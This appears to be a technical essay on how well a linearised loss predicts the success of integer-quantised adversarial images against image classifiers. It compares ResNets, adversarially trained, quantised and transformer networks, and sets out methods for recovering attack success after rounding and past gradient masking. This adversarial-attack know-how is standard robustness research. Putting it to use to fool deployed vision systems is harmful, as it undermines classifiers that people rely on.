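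The attacker can test the approximation over this distance with almost no extra computation. The linearised loss predicts *L*(*x*ₐ) − *g*·*u* for the original image, and the attacker already knows the true loss there from classifying it. In the example, the prediction is 0.275 and the true loss is 0.55. A large gap suggests that the approximation may be inaccurate at this distance, but a small gap is little evidence that it is accurate for candidates in other directions.

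### Thousands of changes at once

Singla and colleagues study saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for a prediction. They criticise the usual methods because they evaluate each input feature as if all the others stayed fixed. The λ rule also evaluates thousands of pixel values this way, but then changes them together.

To second order, the interaction between pixel values *i* and *j* adds *H*ᵢⱼ*q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ to the loss, where *H* is the Hessian. Moving 6,600 values by one level involves 21.8 million pairs. If each pair added 0.00000001, an effect too small to detect by testing a single pixel value, the interactions would together raise the loss by 0.22. The values' individual curvature terms, with second derivatives of the same size, would add only 0.00003. If the signs of the pair terms were random, the terms would nearly cancel, and their total would typically be about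 0.00005.

The signs are not random if the loss curves mainly along its gradient. Singla and colleagues prove that this happens with cross-entropy and ReLU networks when there are many classes and the classifier is almost certain. (The theorem also spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.) The Hessian is then approximately μ*gg*ᵀ for some constant μ, and the second-order term becomes

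$$\tfrac12\,q^{\mathsf T}Hq\approx\tfrac{\mu}{2}(g\cdot q)^2$$

Every move the rule chooses lowers *g*·*q*, so the products for all pairs of moves have the same sign and the interactions add up. But their total depends only on *g*·*q*, the change that the first-order approximation already predicts. Two candidates with the same predicted loss therefore have the same error, and the error doesn't favour one pixel value over another.

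Singla and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. First-order and second-order maps were nearly the same when the network was confident and differed considerably when it was not. The network is usually not confident about an attacked image on the decision boundary, because two classes share the top probability. The loss there can curve in directions that link particular pixels, so the best choice for one pixel value may depend on how its neighbours change.

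### A gradient from a different place

An attack chooses its first direction using the gradient at the original image, but the λ rule uses the gradient at the attacked image. The curved example shows how these gradients can differ. The gradient at the original image is (−0.7, 0.55, −0.6, 0.1), and the attack moved each image value opposite to the sign of its gradient entry. At the attacked image, the fourth entry is −0.2 instead of 0.1. Lowering the fourth image value helped at first, but the attack lowered it too far.

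If a pixel value has a second derivative *h* and does not interact with the others, changing it by *u* changes its gradient entry by *h* times *u*. The entry's sign flips when this change has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude than the original entry, so small entries flip most easily.

Bonnet and colleagues expected disagreements to be rare, but their test of the infinite-λ rule on FGSM images implied a rate of about 50%, the same as for two unrelated gradients. Their own count for FGSM on the same network gives only 29.5%. The first figure is probably higher because it comes from a plot that keeps the least distorted success for each image, and under the infinite-λ rule the least distorted images have the most disagreements. Changing the loss between attack and quantisation may also cause some disagreements.

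A flipped sign often does no harm. The rule returns the fourth value to its original level, which is correct under the true loss because moving it down by a full level would raise the loss by 0.15. But a flip can exclude a useful change. Suppose another value has the same curvature and a gradient entry of −0.4 at the original image, and the attack raises it by 0.9 of a level. The entry at the attacked image is then −0.4 + 0.45 = 0.05. The rule returns the value to its original level for every λ, because that appears to reduce both the distortion and the loss, but raising the value by a full level would have lowered the loss by 0.15 compared with the original level.

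### Wrong predictions and wrong rankings

These causes produce errors in the predicted loss and errors in how the method ranks pixel values by usefulness. A wrong prediction of the loss does no harm as long as the ranking is still right. If the ranking is wrong, the method changes less useful values before more useful ones, and the attacker can learn from checking the loss only that more changes are needed.

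Saturation with two classes is purely an error of the first kind. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla L=\tfrac12(1-L^2)\,\nabla z$$

Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios keep their order even where the predicted loss is far off. With more classes, saturation can also change the order. Suppose the attacked image's probabilities are 0.98 for the rival, 0.01 for the true class and 0.01 for a third class. The gradient of the probability difference then gives the third class's logit about half as much weight as the true class's, although lowering that logit doesn't help the rival overtake the true class. This distortion disappears at the boundary between the true class and the rival. Extreme saturation could also make the gradient too small for the computer to represent accurately.

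In the four-value example, moving value *j* from its original level to the next level in the direction of the attack changes the true loss by

$$-|g_j|+\tfrac{h}{2}\big(1-2|u_j|\big)$$

for the values in *J*, with *h* = 0.5. This gives −0.45 for the first value, −0.30 for the second and −0.35 for the third. The method moves the second before the third because its gradient entry is larger, but the true order is the reverse. The attack had already moved the third value by 0.7 of a level and the second by only 0.3, a difference that the λ rule ignores.

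The mistake is harmless here because (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) both succeed with a squared distortion of 2, though the first has a slightly better true loss (−0.25 compared with −0.20). If the loss at the attacked image were 0.12 instead of −0.1, all the losses would be 0.22 higher. The method's choice, (1, −1, 0, 0), would then fail with a loss of 0.02, while (1, 0, 1, 0) would succeed with −0.03. The method would go on to move all three values and end with a squared distortion of 3.

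On a real image, moderate ranking errors should increase the perturbation's norm only a little. If the chosen values lower the loss on average 80% as much as the best ones would, the attacker needs about 25% more one-level changes. The norm grows with the square root of the number of changes, so it rises by about 12%.

The formula also shows how the infinite-λ image can fail when an intermediate λ would work. If a value has a tiny gradient entry and the attack hardly changed it, the curvature term outweighs the gain, so moving the value raises the true loss. Such values are at the end of the sorted list, so moving them can undo a success reached earlier in the list.

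### Checking the loss, or allowing a margin

Running the classifier on each candidate corrects any error in the predicted loss, including errors caused by ReLU crossings. Bonnet and colleagues keep this check in their follow-up because they consider the linearisation "a crude approximation".

The alternative is a safety margin on the linearised loss. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines a quantity that could serve as this margin. Its γ(ε, *x*) is the largest error of the first-order approximation for any displacement within a region of size ε around *x*, so that

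$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\le|\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

If γ is the value at the attacked image and the region contains the candidate, a linearised loss below −γ guarantees success. But finding γ requires a difficult search. The paper uses 50 steps of PGD, which take about as much computation as 100 runs of the classifier and may still miss the largest error. A margin based on the worst displacement in the region will also usually be too cautious for the attacker's candidate.

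In the curved example, a margin of 0.2 is too small because the image (1, 0, 0, 0), with a linearised loss of −0.225, passes even though its true loss is 0.10. Any margin from 0.225 to just under 0.625 selects the right image, and a margin above this range adds unnecessary distortion. On a real network, the attacker can't find this range without knowing the true losses.

A margin is easier to interpret with log-probabilities. A true loss of −0.2 then means the rival class is about 22% more probable than the true class, regardless of the other classes' probabilities. With plain probabilities, the linearised loss can fall to −3 even though the true loss can't go below −1, so the same margin can mean very different things on different images. Even with log-probabilities, checking the real classifier takes less work than estimating a reliable margin.

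### Recomputing the gradient

The attacker can correct the ranking by computing a new gradient, but not by checking the loss. Suppose the attacker recomputes the gradient after the first move of the example, at (1, 0, 0, 0). The new gradient is (−0.2, 0.55, −0.6, 0.1), so the third value now correctly comes before the second. The next image is (1, 0, 1, 0), with a true loss of −0.25.

On a photograph, the attacker could divide 6,600 moves into ten groups of 660 and recompute the gradient after each group. Each new gradient includes the effects of all the earlier groups, so the approximation misses only the interactions between moves in the same group, which account for 2.2 million of the 21.8 million pairs of moves. The ten gradients would take about as much computation as 20 runs of the classifier, which would roughly double the computation needed for quantisation.

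One way to choose the groups comes from steganography. Bonnet and colleagues describe a scheme that divides a colour image into 12 interleaved grids, four per colour channel, and processes them in turn, starting with green. After each grid, it updates the cost of changing the remaining values, lowering it for changes in the same direction as nearby ones. The scheme models how changes interact in their effect on a detector, but an attacker could instead recompute the classifier's gradient after each grid. Since neighbouring pixels would be in different grids, the new gradient could account for many local interactions.

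Recomputing the gradient doesn't remove the error of a single one-level move. At (1, 0, 0, 0), the new gradient predicts that moving the third value will lower the loss by 0.60, but the curvature reduces this to 0.35. The gradient entry for the fourth value is 0.1, which suggests lowering that value, but lowering it by a full level would raise the loss by 0.15. An attack on float values could take a smaller step, but integer pixel values must change by at least one level. Recomputing the gradient therefore works best when the attack also checks the true loss.

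### Second-order terms

A second-order approximation adds ½*q*ᵀ*Hq* to the linearised loss. This is exact for the example, whose loss has no higher-order terms. The individual decisions are also correct if the attacker uses only the diagonal of *H*, which has one second derivative per pixel value. The rule would then compare λ(*gq* + ½*hq*²) with the distortion and rank the three values correctly, but it would still ignore interactions between pixel values.

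The full Hessian of a large network has too many entries to store, but Singla and colleagues report that multiplying it by a displacement takes about as long as computing a gradient. For ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, they also found an exact formula for the Hessian, *W*(diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ)*W*ᵀ, where the columns of *W* are the gradients of the class logits and *p* is the vector of class probabilities. Decomposing the Hessian for one ImageNet photograph took about 4.2 seconds on a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues report 1.36 seconds for 100 iterations of Euclidean PGD on another ImageNet network, so the decomposition takes roughly as long as 300 iterations, although the hardware differed.

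Computing the Hessian would not improve the approximation for the difference of log-probabilities. The softmax normalizing terms cancel, leaving a difference of logits, and the logits of a ReLU network are linear within each piece. The Hessian at the attacked image is therefore zero, and all the error comes from perturbations that cross into other linear pieces.

*Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete float attack based on second-order information. Sequential quadratic programming replaces a difficult constrained problem with a series of easier ones, each with a quadratic objective and linearised constraints. Here the objective is the squared distortion, and the constraints require the target class to outscore every other class. The quadratic part of each easier problem includes the curvature of the constraints.

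This method alone sometimes failed or produced large perturbations, so Beuzeville and colleagues' attack, SQUAT, begins with first-order steps. It starts from a random image of the target class and takes 2,000 of these steps, then an average of about 20 second-order ones. They compared SQUAT with four other attacks on 500 MNIST digits and a small network trained in three ways: normally, on DDN attacks, and with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. The table gives the median perturbation norm on the 0-to-1 scale and the number of passes through the TRADES network. ALMA and FAB are other attacks that minimise distortion.

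| Attack | Normal training | DDN training | TRADES training | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.28 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| FAB | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| DDN | 1.31 | 2.55 | 1.80 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

SQUAT's perturbations were about 2% smaller than ALMA's on the normally trained network, but 2% and 8% larger on the other two. SQUAT also needed several times as many passes as ALMA.

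It isn't clear that the second-order information produced the gain. The paper has no results for the 2,000 first-order steps alone. It also doesn't specify whether the classifier outputs used in the constraints are logits or probabilities. The test network normally uses ReLUs, so if the outputs were logits, the curvature of the constraints would be zero almost everywhere and the "second-order" steps would solve the same problem as the first-order ones. The only difference would be that each update covers 0.15 of the proposed step instead of 0.3 or 0.9. Finer steps near the end could then explain the improvement.

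The method would also be hard to use on photographs. Beuzeville and colleagues estimate that computing a full Hessian takes *n* forward and *n* backward passes, where *n* is the number of pixel values. For a digit with 784 pixel values, computing 20 Hessians accounts for most of the attack's forward passes. For an image with 150,528 values, 20 Hessians would need about three million passes in each direction, and storing one at 4 bytes per entry would take about 91 gigabytes. Beuzeville and colleagues suggest approximate Hessians or Hessian-vector products as less demanding alternatives.

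In quantisation, an attacker can quickly compute *Hq* and use *g* + *Hq* to estimate the gradient at a candidate image. However, computing the real gradient there takes about the same time and accounts for every ReLU crossing between the original image and the candidate. If the attacker only needs the loss, a single run of the classifier is faster still and gives the exact value.

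## On which classifiers is the approximation accurate?

The linearised loss is much more accurate on adversarially trained classifiers than on naturally trained ones. It is least reliable on classifiers whose training has made the loss highly curved around each image, and on some that round their internal values to a few levels. Only one study directly compares the true and linearised loss on integer images, but research on local linearity mostly supports its result.

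### The comparison on ResNets

Bonnet and colleagues compared the linearised loss with the true loss in 2020 while testing their search for λ. The linearised loss was often inaccurate on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but much more accurate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. They published plots for one image on each ResNet-50 and none for ResNet-18. The plots show the true loss, the linearised loss and *d* as up to 8,000 pixel values move, in sorted order, to their low-loss option.

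Two images can't show how large the error usually is, and the paper gives no average. The plots also have very different loss scales, from −1 to 1 for the natural network but only from −0.015 to 0.015 for the adversarially trained one, although *d* stays below 0.3 in both.

The image used for the adversarially trained network is also unusual, because a *d* below 0.3 was apparently enough to reach the decision boundary, while that network typically withstands perturbations of several levels. Larger perturbations also increase the quantisation displacement. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, returning every value to its low-distortion option displaces the image by a root-mean-square 0.58 of a level, compared with about 0.2 for a weak attack. The plot doesn't show whether the approximation still holds at that distance.

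### Small gradients or low curvature?

Bonnet and colleagues suspect that the match is better because the adversarially trained network has small gradients. Such networks do have small gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba measured them in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), using 10,000 ImageNet images and publicly available models, including Swin transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The table gives the average sum of the absolute entries in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

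| Architecture | Natural | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 | 53 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 | 104 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 | 71 |

A small gradient does not by itself make a linear prediction more accurate. Dividing a loss by 50 also divides its gradient, its curvature and the prediction error by 50. On a plot with a rescaled axis, like the one Bonnet and colleagues drew, the curves would look as far apart as before. If the gradient shrank but the curvature stayed the same, the prediction would be less accurate, because its error would be larger relative to the predicted change.

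Small gradients do help with the error that comes from the softmax function. With two classes and a small change Δ*z* in the logit difference *z*, the error as a share of the predicted change is about

$$\tfrac12\,|L|\,|\Delta z|$$

In the plot for the adversarially trained network, the loss never exceeds 0.015 in magnitude, so *z* changes by at most about 0.06 and the softmax error is below 0.1% of the predicted change. For the natural network, the loss can cover most of the range from 1 to −1, where the S-curve bends strongly. Small gradients could therefore explain much of the difference between the plots.

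They can't explain a smaller error from ReLUs switching on or off, because that switching changes the gradient of *z* itself. A plot of the difference of log-probabilities, which has no softmax error, would separate the two causes. The 2020 paper has no such plot.

### What the gradient signs reveal

The signs of the gradient entries can also be used to test the approximation, because they don't depend on the gradient's size. Bonnet and colleagues inferred from the typical *d* of 0.7 under the infinite-λ rule that about half the signs on ResNet-18 differed between the original image and the FGSM image.

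Their direct counts are lower and can be converted into an approximate cosine between the two gradients. If each pair of entries follows a joint normal distribution with mean zero and the cosine is ρ, a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the pairs have opposite signs.

| Network | Opposite signs after FGSM | Implied cosine | FGSM step needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.5% | 0.60 | up to about one level |
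| ResNet-50 | 34.0% | 0.48 | around one level, more for some images |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 27.8% | 0.64 | several levels for most images |

The adversarially trained network's gradient direction changes slightly less than that of the naturally trained networks, even though FGSM moves the image several times as far. This suggests that its curvature is lower relative to its gradient, because small gradients alone would not produce this result. The evidence is indirect, since a change of loss between attack and quantisation can also flip some signs.

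### Measuring the curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature before and after adversarial training. They trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial images made by DeepFool. They estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature in each of 3,072 perpendicular directions, and averaged them over 100 test images. Adversarial training sharply reduced the curvature, both in this network and in a second one trained on house numbers.

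To estimate the curvature in a direction *z*, they compared two gradients a short distance *h* apart:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}$$

With a finite *h*, the estimate includes the ReLU switches between the two points.

They also derived how gradient and curvature together determine the smallest successful perturbation. Suppose the loss has to rise by *c* before the classifier makes a mistake, and the direction of greatest curvature ν coincides with the gradient *g*. If the loss is quadratic, the smallest perturbation has the norm

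$$\|r^*\| = \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

while the linear prediction is *c*/‖*g*‖. With *c* = 1, ‖*g*‖ = 1 and ν = 4, the true distance is 0.5 and the linear prediction is 1, twice too long. Halving the gradient without changing the curvature gives a true distance of 0.59 and a prediction of 2, more than three times too long. So a smaller gradient helps the approximation only if the curvature falls too.

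The effect on attacks was large. The table shows the network's accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to four levels.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

If the loss were linear, FGSM would be the best possible attack within its limit. On the naturally trained network, it fails on many images where PGD succeeds, so the loss must be far from linear within four levels. After adversarial training, 20 steps of PGD gain only about four percentage points over one step. The network is harder to fool, but a single gradient step finds nearly all the adversarial images that PGD finds.

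Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that linearity is beneficial, which appears to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish linearity from steepness, because a linear loss is easy to push below zero only if it is steep.

The curvature that remains in the adversarially trained network also causes less error in the λ rule, because it is more closely aligned with the gradient. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature rose from 0.43 to 0.90, and the work of Singla and colleagues implies that curvature along the gradient does not change the ranking of the pixel values.

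Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature to test whether this itself makes them robust. Their method, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the gradients at *x* and at *x* + *hz*, where *z* points along the signs of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to eight levels, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Low curvature therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

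### Training for a linear loss

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* defines a more direct measure, γ, which is the largest error of the first-order approximation within a given perturbation limit. The paper measures γ on CIFAR-10 with a limit of eight levels, for networks adversarially trained with different numbers of PGD steps.

| PGD steps in training | γ, order of magnitude | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under a strong attack |
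|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The loss is cross-entropy, so an error of 0.1 means that the predicted probability of the true class is off by about 10%, and an error of 10 means it is off by a factor of about 22,000. Adversarial training does not guarantee a linear loss, since training with one or two steps produces a network with a very non-linear loss and no robustness to strong attacks.

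If the loss is smooth, an error of 0.1 at eight levels would shrink to about 0.002 at one level, which is small enough for most quantisation decisions. This extrapolation is unreliable for a network with sharp bends. The paper does not measure γ at one level.

The paper then adds γ to the training loss, along with the change that the gradient predicts at the point where the error is largest. Training searches for that point with only a few gradient steps. With two steps, a ResNet-152 kept 47.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks limited to four levels, compared with 39.7% for a network trained adversarially with 30 steps. The ResNet-152 took seven hours to train and the adversarially trained network took 36, both on the same 128 processors.

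Weak attacks also measured robustness more accurately on the network trained for linearity. Strengthening the attack on CIFAR-10 lowered that network's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the adversarially trained network. Some of the apparent robustness of ordinary adversarial training may therefore come from a loss that is hard for attacks to search.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* measures the error only at the FGSM image, which avoids searching for the largest error. If the FGSM step is a whole number of levels, that image is an integer image, so this is one of the few published measures that an attacker could apply to whole-level changes without modification. However, FGSM changes every pixel value, whereas the λ rule usually changes a small share of them.

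### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks can make a network's loss sharply non-linear within a single epoch. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trace it with a measure called gradient alignment:

$$E\left[\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\ \nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\right]$$

Here η is random noise that changes each pixel value by up to ε in either direction. The measure is 1 if the loss is linear within that range and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated.

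They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM images with a step of eight levels. Around epoch 23, the gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the network had become twice as robust.

The network had learned to do well on its training examples without becoming robust. FGSM tests only one point for each image, a full step along the signs of the gradient. Training can curve the loss so that the network classifies that point correctly, even if it still misclassifies perturbed images closer to the original.

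Catastrophic overfitting can also occur in a very small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it in one with a single convolutional layer and four filters. Afterward, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Starting FGSM from a random point allowed training on CIFAR-10 to work up to a perturbation limit of nine levels instead of six, but accuracy under attack was zero at ten. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the improvement to the shorter average perturbation, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. A fixed FGSM step of seven levels instead of eight, without any randomness, worked about as well.

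Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented catastrophic overfitting at every limit they tried, up to 32 levels, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. On ImageNet, ordinary FGSM training with limits of two and four levels did not cause catastrophic overfitting, so the problem depends on the data as well as the method.

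The λ rule is likely to fail on a network whose gradient alignment is near zero, because the gradient at the attacked image may be unrelated to the gradient at the integer image. However, the published alignment is for noise of up to eight levels, whereas rounding a strong perturbation adds noise of up to half a level. The alignment at ε = 0.5 would therefore be a better measure for quantisation.

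### Gradients that hide adversarial images

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial images even though such images exist. Its causes include catastrophic overfitting and saturation. In the measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ten-step PGD failed against the natural ResNet-50 on 0.25% of the images. The gradients on those images averaged 0.03, about 100,000 times smaller than on the rest. But AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Saturation is the likely explanation, since the network probably gave one class a probability of almost 1 on the images where PGD failed.

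Researchers usually check for masking with an attack that does not use the network's gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a CURE network with SPSA, which estimates a direction from the network's outputs for randomly perturbed images. The network kept 44.5% accuracy under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD. PGD, which uses gradients, was the stronger attack, so this test showed no sign of masking.

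An attacker can check the λ rule in a similar way with little computation, by moving the first few hundred values in the sorted list and, separately, the same number of values chosen at random from *J*. If the first change doesn't lower the true loss more than the second, the ranking is useless.

### Networks with quantised weights and activations

Small devices often run networks whose weights, and sometimes activations (the values passed between layers), have only a few possible levels. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) attacked networks with one to four bits per number. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 79% for the network with one-bit weights and activations, and 88% or 89% for the others.

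| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| SPSA (no gradients) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO (estimated gradients) | 0% | 0% | 56% | 73% |

Quantising only the weights made almost no difference. A network with one-bit weights is still a smooth or piecewise linear function of the pixels, so its gradient is as meaningful as before. Quantising the activations made the gradient less reliable. The network with one-bit activations seems robust to FGSM and BIM, but SPSA fools it on most images, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

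Bernhard and colleagues attribute ZOO's failure to the staircase shape of quantised activations. ZOO estimates a slope by changing a pixel value slightly and measuring the effect on the output. The estimate is usually zero because every activation stays on the same step, but occasionally an activation jumps to the next step and the estimate is very large. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids this problem by using the straight-through gradient, which ignores the steps.

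They also suggest that ZOO estimates the true gradient better where it succeeds, because on most of these networks its successful perturbations were smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. But ZOO succeeded on far fewer images, probably the easiest ones, and this alone could explain why its perturbations were smaller.

BIM failed on the one-bit network while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, although both used gradients. This is possibly because BIM used cross-entropy, which saturates, while the other attack used the logits. That would fit the diagnosis by Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, that quantised networks have vanishing gradients and only seem robust. Their remedy is temperature scaling, which generally means multiplying all the logits by the same positive number before the softmax. This keeps the order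 of the classes, and so the classifier's answers, the same, but makes the gradients large enough to use.

If the true class leads its only rival by 20 logits, the cross-entropy gradient is about 0.000000002 times the gradient of the logit difference. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the lead to 2 and raises this softmax factor to about 0.12. Gupta and Ajanthan report near-perfect success rates on quantised networks with this change. An attacker who applies the λ rule to the difference of log-probabilities doesn't need to rescale the logits, because that difference does not saturate. But neither approach removes the steps in the activations.

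Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, studied neural networks on microcontrollers, with 8-bit or 16-bit weights and activations. They consider an exact gradient impossible to calculate for these networks because the number of bits after the binary point varies within a layer. An attacker can instead convert the network to full precision, attack the copy and submit the result to the real device. Costa and Pinto found that such attacks transfer poorly, partly because the gradients of the two versions are poorly aligned and partly because quantisation can map an original and an altered value to the same number.

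The λ method could at least use the full-precision copy for the gradient and the ranking, and check each candidate image on the device itself. This check would catch every image that fools only the copy.

### Vision transformers

For vision transformers, there is indirect evidence at only one level. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to have small gradients at ordinary images, without using any adversarial images. The table compares its accuracy under AutoAttack with that of naturally and adversarially trained versions.

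| Largest change per pixel value | Natural | Small gradients | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.2% | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| 1 level | 0.0% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 levels | 0.0% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| 4 levels | 0.0% | 51.6% | 56.1% |

The training controlled the gradient only at the original image. A small gradient there would give little protection if the loss curved sharply within one level, but the network was almost as robust to one-level changes as the adversarially trained network. The gap in robustness between the two networks widens for larger changes, as expected if the gradient at the original image becomes less informative with distance. The close match at one level may be partly because the adversarially trained network was trained against changes of four levels. It might have been more robust at one level if it had been trained with a smaller limit.

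The activation function mattered a great deal. The same training failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, which reached only 6.8% accuracy under attack and 16.9% without one. Replacing the ReLUs with GeLU, a smooth function, raised these to 30.0% and 60.3%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so training can't reliably reduce it by small steps. Swin transformers use smooth activations, which should also help the λ rule, because a gradient that changes gradually is more likely to remain valid one level away.

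Bonnet and colleagues compared the linearised loss with the actual loss directly, but their plots cover only two versions of ResNet-50. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured gradients and robustness in transformers, and Bernhard and colleagues measured attack success on low-precision networks. For both model classes, the error of the linearised loss at one-level changes is still inferred rather than measured. The ResNet plots also don't show how accurate the approximation is for models that process images together with text, whose output is usually more than a choice from a fixed list of classes. Testing a classifier directly takes one gradient per image and one run of the classifier for each point on the curve.
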